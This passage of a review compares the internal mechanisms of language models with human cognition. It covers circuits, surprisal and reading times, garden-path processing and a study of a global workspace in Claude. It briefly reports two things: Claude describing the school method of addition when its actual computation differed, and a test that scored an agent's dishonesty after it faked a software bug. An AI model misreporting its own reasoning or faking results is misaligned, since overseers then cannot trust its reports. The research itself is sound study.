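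More recent work has mainly weakened the idea that there is one circuit to find. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. They took two prompts that repeat different names and copied the output of a few heads at the last token from one run to the other. They then looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model switch to the other answer more than 90 per cent of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the others needed two, although all six models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate. These numbers are far below 26 because the test identifies only the heads that are enough to switch the answer. A list of heads describes only one of the models, whereas "discard the repeated name" might describe all six, though He and colleagues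 didn't test that.

The same was true of larger models. Three models from one family almost always recalled a country's capital correctly. Carrying the answer took two heads in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in both the smaller and the larger one. He and colleagues also found that the usual way of checking such claims is unreliable. When they judged circuits by their accuracy on 100 prompts, they accepted 38 per cent of claims that were false by half a percentage point. A test that keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough avoided this error and confirmed 220 of 223 claims about seven models.

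Faithfulness scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an automatic method found circuits using one version of the GPT-2 task, and their scores changed when the names came in another order or a third person appeared. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the same task to examine whether circuits explain a model's errors. An average like 87 per cent can't show this, since a circuit could match the model's average preference but make errors on different sentences.

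### Adding on a clock face

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it became almost perfect on sums outside that set.

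The network had learned to treat numbers as angles, as if a clock face had 113 hours. Let $\omega=2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. The network represents $a$ by $\cos\omega a$ and $\sin\omega a$, does the same for $b$, and combines them by the rules for adding angles:

$$\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

$$\sin\omega(a+b)=\sin\omega a\,\cos\omega b+\cos\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

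It doesn't have to divide by 113, because 126 steps around the circle end at the same place as 13. The final matrix then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\omega(a+b-c)=\cos\omega(a+b)\,\cos\omega c+\sin\omega(a+b)\,\sin\omega c$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

A single circle isn't precise enough. With $k=1$, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 13, which scores 1. With $k=20$, it scores only 0.44, but another wrong answer, 30, scores 0.998. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for 13, 1.44 for 14 and 1.58 for 30, so the right answer stands out. These two values of $k$ are just an illustration; the network used five frequencies.

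Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting either the proposed circuit or everything else at different stages of training. The circuit formed before the network suddenly improved on new sums, which happened while a training penalty on large weights was removing the memorised answers.

The identities are old mathematics, and "angle" and "frequency" are human concepts, but none of them describes how a person does the sum. Someone who searched this network for a carried digit, or for a step that subtracts 113, would have been looking for the wrong thing. The account may not be final, since researchers have already revised their explanation of one layer in such networks twice.

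### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that maps how a large model's features influence one another as the model answers a single prompt. In one example, they traced a Claude 3.5 model adding 36 and 59. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one mechanism estimated the sum at roughly 92, another indicated that it ends in 95, and a third indicated that its last digit is 5. The rough estimate rules out 195, which also ends in 95, and the three together favour 95.

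When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens. The researchers had traced a different method. The mismatch is probably because people have written many explanations of the school method that a model can imitate, but none of these describe how to get the answer within the model's own layers.

A researcher who looked for the "carry" from the model's explanation might have seemed to find it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues found a direction that behaved like a carried 1 when they swapped its value between sums, but deleting the direction barely affected the model's addition.

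Still, the mechanism is partly familiar. Beckmann and Queloz point out that working with remainders after division by 10 or 100 resembles how people carry digits. People also round numbers and look at last digits, for instance to check a bill. But the model combines a rough estimate with the final digits to get an exact answer, which is the unfamiliar part. A trace covers only one prompt, but Beckmann and Queloz cite other studies from 2024 and 2025 that also found large models using remainders to add, in some cases alongside rough estimates.

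### Several mechanisms for one answer

Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models normally use many simple methods in parallel, each of which would be unreliable alone, rather than one general method. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words such as "plays" and "sport" make all sports more likely, including football. Separately, the name makes basketball more likely and suppresses the alternatives. GPT-2's circuit for the Mary and John example also has some parallel methods, since both duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect the repeated name.

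They also count the five frequencies in modular addition as an example, but it seems a weak one because all five do the same calculation with a different value of $k$. An estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 are a better example because they are different kinds of information.

One network learned to play the board game Othello only from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". Researchers looked inside it for linear directions that represented "black" and "white" on each square, but didn't find them. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg looked instead for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and could read the whole board almost perfectly. When they edited these directions, the network's moves changed to fit the altered board. Ordinary human categories did describe this network, though the first pair researchers tried did not.

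But "mine" and "yours" describe what the network tracks, not how it computes this. Preliminary analysis suggests that it uses many local rules, whereas a person would state one rule for the whole board. One of these local rules seems to apply only when a player has just moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a certain state.

Beckmann and Queloz hypothesize that people prefer a few general principles because they can hold only a few things in mind at once. They suggest that a transformer can use many special rules because each layer has dozens of heads and thousands of neurons. But training can also favor general principles, as the penalty on large weights did in models trained on modular addition.

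Studies of logical reasoning found a circuit that follows an argument's form, as a logician would, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its conclusion is implausible, such as "some apples are institutions". If these studies are right, researchers can find a mechanism that fits a human category perfectly and still mispredict the model's behavior.

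## Do transformers process sentences as people do?

A model can use a category such as "subject" and still process a sentence quite differently from a human reader. To compare the two, researchers check whether people slow down at words to which a model gives a low probability, and whether the model's activations vary in step with recorded brain activity. They can also trace the steps inside a model and compare them with the steps psychologists propose for people. A match with reading times is the weakest evidence of similar processing, since the same words can be predictable to two very different systems.

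### Surprisal and reading times

People read predictable words faster. To measure predictability, psychologists traditionally asked people to continue an unfinished sentence and counted how many of them produced a given word. This works badly for unlikely words, such as "cassowary" after "I purchased a", because hardly anyone produces them. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) points out that comparing two such words reliably could take many millions of participants. A language model avoids this problem because it gives every word a probability at once.

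Surprisal turns that probability into a measure of difficulty. Take Oh and Linzen's example, "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". Suppose a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of one half, while a reader who doesn't know the fact would put it at one in a thousand. The surprisals are

$$-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 \text{ bit} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log_2 \tfrac{1}{1000} \approx 10 \text{ bits}$$

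According to surprisal theory, words with higher surprisal take more effort to read. In an invented example, if each bit of surprisal added 4 milliseconds of reading time, the model would predict a 4-millisecond delay for a word that actually slows the reader by 40.

To score a model, researchers first predict reading times from things that matter anyway, such as the length and frequency of each word. They then add the model's surprisal and see how much more probable the prediction makes the observed times:

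$$\Delta LL = \log L(\text{baseline} + \text{surprisal}) - \log L(\text{baseline})$$

In early studies, models that predicted text better also scored better on this measure. From about 2022, the trend reversed. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters, against the reading times of 181 people who read short stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. In every family, the fit worsened as model size increased. The larger models gave nouns and adjectives too little surprisal and underestimated how long people spend on names. Oh and Schuler suspect that these models memorise sequences from their training text.

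How well a model predicts human reading times depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023) reports that most models of current sizes fit reading times best after about two billion training tokens, after which their predictions diverge from human expectations. Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion words, about 150,000 times what a child encounters by the age of 12.

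### Earlier layers fit better

These comparisons all used the prediction from a model's last layer. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) looked at the other layers too. They used the "logit lens", which converts the residual stream after an earlier layer into word probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. They did this for 21 models and 15 sets of human data. The table shows some of their scores, averaged over models and multiplied by 1,000. The scores are only comparable within a row.

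| Text and measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Natural Stories, maze task | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |
| Dundee newspaper editorials, gaze duration | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| Filler sentences from an experiment, gaze duration | 8.9 | 8.4 | 12.0 |

In self-paced reading, people press a key to see each new word. In the maze task, they choose the plausible continuation from two candidates, which takes longer and demands more attention to context. The first two rows use the same stories, but the early layers fit the self-paced reading times and the late layers fit the maze times. Kuribayashi and colleagues see a parallel with human processing, where quick responses reflect early stages and slow ones reflect later stages.

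With each model's best layer in place of its last, the larger models fitted human data as well as the smaller ones or better. Some of this could be luck, because a model with 64 layers has more chances of a good score than one with 12. But luck can't explain all of it, because on the reading data where the trend had reversed most clearly, typically around 80 per cent of a large model's internal layers beat the best last-layer score in its family. The share was often lower with the "tuned lens", a variant that first corrects for differences between layers. Larger models still fitted the maze data from Natural Stories worse than smaller ones did, and larger multilingual models still fitted human data worse in several languages.

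The result does not show that early layers parse sentences as people do, because their surprisal correlates closely with that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it and has no grammar.

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) makes the same point in its title, and adds that word frequency alone seems to explain much of surprisal's effect on reading times. Kuribayashi and colleagues offer the more favourable explanation that people have limited working memory and, like the early layers, make little use of distant context. On either account, the early layers predict reading times well because most of the transformer's processing of a sentence happens after them.

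*Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) reports that Kuribayashi and colleagues have since found that shallow layers better fit natural reading, while deeper layers better fit the difficulty of demanding syntax. The parallel between depth and time is still loose, since Kuribayashi and colleagues could not confirm it for other measures, such as the time readers spend on a word when they return to it.

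### Less superhuman models

Oh and Linzen think current models have the wrong kind of memory for modeling how people read. Their long-term memory holds far more facts and phrases than any reader's. Their short-term memory is nearly perfect, because attention can reach any earlier word in the context and nothing fades. When a passage repeats, for example, models predict its words the second time with probabilities close to one, whereas people predict them much less accurately and don't read the passage as fast as they would if they remembered it word for word.

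People also confuse similar items in memory much more than models do. Readers struggle with "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" because they have to work out which of three nouns goes with "ate", but model probabilities don't predict how much readers slow down there. People sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty", a type of error that transformers make far less often.

Oh and Linzen therefore want models with human-like memory. They suggest training on at most 100 million words, limiting a model's access to earlier words, and rewarding it for giving probability to words similar to the correct one, so that other cities also become likely where "Tupelo" is correct. In several studies, restricting a model's access to earlier words improved its fit to reading times.

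*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* reports a contrary result from transformers trained with and without a fading memory, on a realistic amount of text for a child. The fading memory helped the models learn language, including syntax, but made their surprisal a worse predictor of reading times. The usual explanations of why better language models predict reading times less well couldn't account for this. Perhaps the models didn't forget the way people do. Oh and Linzen note that existing methods make words fade with time or with their frequency, while human memory may lose whole phrases or mix up similar ones.

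They call the current evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory. To test the claim about facts, they suggest giving people sentences like the one about Elvis, timing them, and then asking them what they knew beforehand.

### Brain recordings

The N400 is a negative swing in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Researchers had found that larger models predicted brain recordings better but reading times worse. Kuribayashi and colleagues attribute this conflict to the choice of layers, because many brain studies included the middle layers and most reading studies didn't.

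In their own data, later layers generally fitted the N400 better than early ones. But one set of recordings, from University College London, suggests that the result can depend heavily on the method. The first fifth of the layers did best with the logit lens, at 57.5 against 32.3 for the last fifth, while the last fifth did best with the tuned lens, at 37.1 against 11.3 for the first. Ready-made tuned lenses existed for only 14 of the 21 models, so part of the difference may come from the choice of models.

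Studies of brain scans usually skip surprisal and predict the recording from the activations themselves. For each location $v$ in the brain, they fit a linear regression on the activation vector $h_t$ at word $t$:

$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \beta_v^{\top} h_t + b_v$$

Kuribayashi and colleagues cite similar studies by Schrimpf and others (2021) and two other groups, which suggest that different areas of the brain match different layers. They also warn that the method complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. GPT-2 small supplies 768 numbers per word and the largest model they tested supplies 9,216, so the regression has 12 times as many inputs for the larger model.

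The regression has the same weakness as a probe. A brain and a model that receive the same story both encode how common each word is and how far the sentence has progressed, and any such shared property improves the fit. A good fit therefore shows that the activations contain information related to the recording, but not that the brain and the model computed that information in the same way, or that grammar contributed to the fit.

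Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, cite a 2025 study by Krieger and colleagues, who found that model probabilities mix up two influences on the brain's response, the reader's expectations about what comes next and mere associations between words. "Waitress", "customer" and "served" are associated whoever serves whom, but a reader who has understood the sentence should expect the waitress to serve the customer more than the reverse. Nair and Phillips add that model probabilities fail to capture how people respond when such roles are reversed.

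### Attention as retrieval from memory

Researchers who compare mechanisms start from a theory of what people do. According to the theory of cue-based retrieval, a reader who reaches a verb has to retrieve its subject from working memory. The verb supplies cues, such as "noun" and "plural", and the reader retrieves the item that matches them best. Another noun that matches some of the cues interferes with retrieval.

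In 2021, Ryu and Lewis pointed out that attention works in much the same way. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) sets out the parallel. At the current position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$, which plays the part of the cues. Each position $j$ up to that point has a key vector $k_j$, which plays the part of an item's features in memory. Leaving out a scaling factor, the attention weight depends on how well they match:

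$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

Ryu and Lewis (2022), in *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, used the parallel to measure interference. They computed the entropy of attention patterns, which in its simplest form is

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log_2 a_{ij}$$

After "The keys to the cabinet", an attention head that puts all its weight on "keys" has an entropy of zero. If it divides its weight equally between "keys" and "cabinet", the entropy is one bit, and the two nouns compete. Ryu and Lewis report that this entropy matches the theory's predictions about interference and helps predict reading times independently of surprisal.

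A single retrieval by an attention head resembles one in the theory of human memory, even though the engineers who designed attention weren't trying to model memory. But the theory also assumes that retrieval takes effort, so a reader makes only one or two retrievals per word. GPT-2 small, the model Ryu and Lewis studied in 2021, has 144 heads and thus makes 144 retrievals per word if each head counts as one. Ryu and Lewis analysed the few heads whose attention followed the links they were interested in. The model doesn't need to limit its retrievals, which may be why interference affects it so little.

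Attention heads may also differ from people in what they retrieve. Yoshida et al. (2025), in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention operates on syntactic structures. Attention over structures predicted self-paced reading times better, although each model helped predict them in ways the other did not. The researchers conclude that people keep both the words and the structure in memory. If so, ordinary attention over tokens matches only part of what people retrieve.

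A good fit between transformers and human data also doesn't show that people use anything like attention. *Human Sentence Processing* (2020) found that transformers explained reading times and brain recordings better than a recurrent network did, and took this as evidence for cue-based retrieval. But *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) reported that recurrent models match transformers at predicting measures of human comprehension. Recurrent models compress everything they have read into a fixed-size vector and can't look back at individual words.

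### Garden-path sentences

Someone who reads "After the politician signed the bill" will probably assume that the politician signed the bill. If the next word is "was", that reading fails, because "the bill" has to be the subject of a new clause. People slow down sharply at such points. Psychologists disagree about whether people hold one reading at a time or several, and whether they then repair the first reading or start again.

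Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, ran the same tests on two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They compared the probability of a comma after "the bill", which fits the first reading, with that of "was". They also used sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song", which could end there or continue with "was too long". Pythia gave the misleading reading higher probability in the first type of sentence and the other reading higher probability in the second. This matches the human data, in which readers have less trouble with the second type.

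To find out why, they used sparse autoencoders to look for the features that most affected Pythia's preference. They labelled 65 by hand for the first type and 155 for the second. Most features in the lower layers detected single words, and even a detector for "the" had some influence, although "the" fits both readings equally well. In the upper layers, they found features for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. When they turned the subject features up and the object features off at "bill", and adjusted the features for the ends of clauses, Pythia switched to the other reading. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

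So Pythia uses something like grammatical categories here, along with cues that a grammarian would consider irrelevant. When a sentence is ambiguous, it also represents both readings. More than half the features for each reading were active, and a probe trained to detect the link between the verb and the last noun gave both analyses some probability.

This could explain why surprisal predicts much less difficulty at garden paths than people have. Suppose a model gives the correct but unexpected reading a weight of 20 per cent. When "was" rules out the alternative, the ambiguity adds only

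$$-\log_2 0.2 \approx 2.3 \text{ bits}$$

to the word's surprisal, about as much as any mildly unexpected word. A reader who had committed to the wrong analysis would have to build a new one. Oh and Linzen suspect the same cause, since a model with ample memory can afford to keep several structures in play.

To test for reanalysis, Hanna and Mueller asked questions about completed sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" should be no, because somebody fed the chicken to the boy. People often say yes, as if they had kept their first reading. Pythia did no better than chance, but Gemma got 83 per cent of the questions right for one type of sentence and 71 per cent for the other.

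If Gemma repaired its first analysis, the features that had favoured one reading or the other should also influence its answers. But the features behind its answers overlapped with those earlier ones by 0 per cent for one type of sentence and 0.2 per cent for the other, and manipulating the earlier ones barely changed its accuracy. Hanna and Mueller also found no influential new syntactic features, which reanalysis would require. Many of the features that did influence the answers simply promoted "yes", and some of those were active on phrases such as "Of course".

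The evidence that Pythia represents both readings is stronger than the evidence that Gemma doesn't reanalyse. People slow down at "was", but the test examined the model later, when it answered a question, so it could have missed a revision at "was". The feature lists are also incomplete. On a scale where 1 means the selected features reproduce the model's preference, the two sets in Pythia scored 3.48 and 0.20. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that they can't rule out reanalysis.

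### Does a hard task force similar solutions?

Futrell and Mahowald expect at least some of these parallels because they think a problem with as many constraints as language has few solutions. They cite artificial vision networks, which developed striking similarities to the visual system, and Ryu and Lewis's work on attention.

In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) argues that language models are poor models of human processing at every one of Marr's levels. At the level of implementation, neural network pioneers long ago gave up on biology in favour of whatever worked. At the level of algorithms, he says, nature has many exceptions to the idea that systems facing the same problem converge on the same solution. For example, sharks and dolphins both hunt fish, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. He also thinks language consists of distinct problems, each of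 which could have its own solution, whereas vision may be a single problem with many constraints. At the level of the task, a model may reproduce human behaviour, but researchers still have to connect its description of that behaviour to processes that a brain could carry out.

He asks readers to imagine two aliens who land on Earth, read nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists, and then asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Medical researchers, by contrast, choose an animal because they already know it shares the relevant mechanism. They study tumours in mice, which share cancer pathways with people, and influenza in ferrets, whose lungs are similar to ours.

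Resnik still finds language models useful as tools, such as for estimating word probabilities. Nair and Phillips agree but think those probabilities explain less than their popularity suggests. They compare surprisal theory to a 1960s theory with which psychologists hoped to predict a sentence's difficulty from the grammatical transformations needed to derive it. The older theory got some broad contrasts right but failed on the details. Surprisal predicts which words will be hard, but it doesn't explain what a reader does, step by step, on reaching them. In a language model, predictable words are easy only because they are probable, whereas in people other processes may contribute.

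They prefer models that specify those processes, such as predictive coding, in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and passes on the errors. A recent model of this type, whose authors include Nair and Resnik, predicted natural reading about as well as language models of similar size. Like the recurrent networks, it shows that very different mechanisms can fit reading times equally well.

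Futrell and Mahowald reply that psychologists have made too much of the division into separate problems, since there is much evidence that people use sound, syntax and meaning together. They add that dolphin scientists who suddenly had sharks to study would learn a great deal about hunting even if the mechanisms differed. This is a fair defence of studying models, but it no longer depends on convergence and gives no reason to assume that a model processes sentences as people do.

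The evidence on convergence is mixed. If the shared task of predicting words made systems process sentences alike, models should become more human-like as they get better at it. Judged by the last layer, they do so only up to a point, and then become less human-like. A defender of convergence could say that people solve a different problem, because they have to predict words with little memory and limited experience. This is plausible and close to Oh and Linzen's view, but it weakens the argument, because convergence would then depend on sharing the right constraints, which researchers would have to specify in advance.

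The mechanisms support a narrower claim, that transformers resemble people in what they represent and in single operations. Pythia-70M, for example, has features for subjects and objects, and attention resembles cue-based retrieval in human memory. But transformers differ from people in how many operations they run at once and in what happens when a first analysis fails. At a fine enough scale, even transformers have little in common with one another. He and colleagues found that models of the same architecture had different numbers of heads doing the same job.

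Anyone explaining a model therefore needs separate tests for "subject" and "reanalysis." A subject is part of a sentence, whereas reanalysis is something a reader does, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, recommend comparing models that differ in a single respect to find out which properties are needed for a human-like result. Work on memory already does this. The model in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* has much less retrieval capacity than an ordinary transformer and shows the kind of interference that people do. This result is better evidence about human memory than a good fit to human data from a model with 144 attention heads, because it shows which limit produces the effect.

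## Do belief, emotion and other cognitive constructs pick out mechanisms in models?

Researchers who look inside a model for a cognitive construct, such as belief or working memory, usually find vectors that match part of its definition, but this does not show that the vectors match the rest. The construct helps explain the model only if it lets researchers predict the result of an intervention that they could not predict from a neutral description of the same vectors.

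Suppose someone labels a direction in activation space "fear". The direction could also be described neutrally, as one that is active on texts about frightened people and makes words like "afraid" more probable. If adding the direction only produces more such words, the label "fear" adds nothing to the neutral description. The label is informative if the model also starts choosing the safer of two bets in a question with no emotional language, because we could have predicted that from the label but not from the neutral description.

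### The Jacobian lens

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, where the other processors can read it. The person can then report it, keep it in mind and reason with it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something with these functions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from reportability and built a tool, the Jacobian lens, to find what the model is ready to put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a tiny change to the residual stream $h$ at one position $t$ would change the final layer at that position and all later ones. They averaged the result over positions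 and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final vectors into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" is the one that makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. The averaging matters because it removes the effects of any particular context. What remains is a readiness to use the word, not a plan to write it next. (The logit lens, which skips the remaining layers, amounts to assuming that $J_\ell$ changes nothing.)

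The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

To intervene, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two words. They put the directions for "spider" and "ant" into a matrix $V$, and use its pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ to measure how much of each the activation contains:

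$$c=V^{+}h,\qquad h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" ends up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and is otherwise unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude normally answers 8. After the swap it answers 6, although the prompt names neither animal.

### Five properties of a workspace

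| Property | What Gurnee and colleagues did | Result in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Asked Claude to think of a sport or other item, then swapped it for another before the answer | The new item was among the five most probable answers in 88 per cent of trials |
| Deliberate control | Told Claude to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" topped the lens readout in several layers |
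| Reasoning | Swapped the unspoken middle step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changed to match in 70 per cent |
| Flexible use | Made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts about capitals, languages and so on | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| Selectivity | Swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude worked on a Spanish passage | Claude called the passage French but continued it in Spanish |

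The result on report is the least surprising, since the lens was built to find directions that promote words. The results on reasoning are better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues located the middle step by another method, averaging activations over prompts that imply it, and split the resulting direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part carried only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they held the relevant J-space values fixed. They also found that swapping the animals took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answers. If the "spider" direction worked simply because it contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

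The theory predicts most about which tasks a swap will affect. Swapping the direction that stores a passage's language from Spanish to French changed Claude's answers on only some tasks. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish. If we knew only that the direction stores the language, we would expect the swap to affect everything Claude does with the passage.

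Line length gave a similar result. Claude can break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. When Claude is asked how long a line is, the number appears in the J-space, and a swap from the forties to the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where it broke lines.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position. In the most severe version of this test, Claude got almost none of the two-step questions right and did much worse than a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at translation and summarising. But it still judged sentiment and grammatical acceptability about as well as before. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because the written working served the same function as the workspace.

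This pattern fits the theory's division between deliberate and automatic processing, but the division isn't independent of the results. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a model's automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space, and they can't say in advance which tasks those will be. Under that definition, the prediction that automatic tasks survive without the J-space would be true by definition.

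A training experiment avoids this problem. If Claude reasons with things it is ready to say, then changing what it would say if asked to reflect should change how it acts when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections about honesty and other principles. In a test where an agent had faked a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, though nobody asked it to reflect. Many theories could explain this drop, since training on essays about honesty might make a model more honest. It is stronger evidence that the score rose back to 0.22 when they removed the lens directions for words such as "ethical". In a second test, the same kind of removal undid only part of the improvement.

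### Ignition, capacity and delay

Anthropic invited three commentaries and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One is by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of workspace theory. They call the work a landmark but ask for tests whose results could count against it.

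One test concerns "ignition", in which a stimulus barely strong enough for a person to notice either takes over activity across the brain or quickly fades. To imitate such a stimulus, Gurnee and colleagues blended the vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Global workspace theory predicts this, but they cite earlier work by Janiak and others, who had a different motivation and found similar sharp boundaries in middle layers. The effect may therefore be a general property of such networks and not a sign of a workspace.

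Capacity is harder to compare. About 25 lens directions are active at a time, whereas Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory at three or four items. But many of the directions overlap. For example, after the word "shark", the lens also shows "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer.

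Two further tests were for effects that a neutral description would give little reason to expect. According to Dehaene and Naccache, people and animals can learn without conscious access that one stimulus follows another, but not if the two are separated by a second or two. The equivalent test for Claude used a sequence in which the first word determines the last, such as "violin" and "river", with other words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space hurt Claude's predictions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

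The other test used a passage that implies France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. Depending on the prompt, Claude had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace barely affected Claude's ability to name the implied country, but Claude wrongly answered "France" about five times as often when it had to name a different one.

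### A workspace or a working memory?

Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, divide the claim about Claude into three. The weakest is that some of Claude's representations are available for report and reasoning, and they find the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form one connected stream, and that shared mechanisms control what enters the stream and what effects it has. The strongest is that this stream is a full workspace, which takes in information from separate modules and sends it back to all of them.

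Butlin and colleagues are not convinced of the second claim. Directions that promote words might have little else in common, even if each has wide effects. Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence of shared mechanisms. When they switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads that best relay J-space content, Claude went from reporting a concept they had planted in its activations in 54 per cent of trials to 9 per cent. Butlin and colleagues consider this the right kind of evidence but inconclusive, because the heads might relay only fragments of the J-space. On the third claim, Gurnee and colleagues agree that they haven't found separate modules.

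Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He thinks one can explain them without a theory of consciousness. To compute (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass, a model has to store the 7 somewhere. If many circuits produce or use such intermediate results, it is efficient to keep each in a consistent direction, much as programmers agree on a format for passing data around. Nanda takes no strong position on the comparison with a workspace. He says it seemed to make useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into an after-the-fact interpretation. On some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step. A simpler explanation for those cases could be that "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness.

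A shared store for intermediate results would explain the experiments on reasoning and flexible use. It gives less reason to expect that a delay matters, or that avoiding a word depends on the J-space more than saying it does. Those results favour "workspace" over "working memory", but they are among the newest and least tested. Until someone repeats them on other models, "working memory" is the safer name because it claims less.

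Much of the human construct is missing from Claude or untested. In the brain, activity loops back and sustains itself, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. It can write down an intermediate result and read it again, but this carries much less information. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explainer, concludes that the results don't settle the question. Removing parts of the J-space made Claude describe its own experience in flat, mechanical language, but it had the same effect when Claude described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. Those parts seem to help Claude write about anyone's experience, including its own.

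### Keeping track of who believes what

Psychologists test whether a child understands belief by telling a story in which someone is wrong about something. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) studies how a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters handles similar stories. Two characters each fill a container, and they might not see what the other is doing. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer while Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must then answer questions such as what Bob believes the bottle contains.

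The model labels characters and objects by the order in which they appear. At the word "beer", it stores the labels for the first character and the first object. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it looks back for the position with matching labels, then fetches the word "beer" in a second lookup. If the story says that Bob can see Carla, the model creates another label for this relation and uses it to add Carla's actions to what Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues supported this account with causal interventions on the labels.

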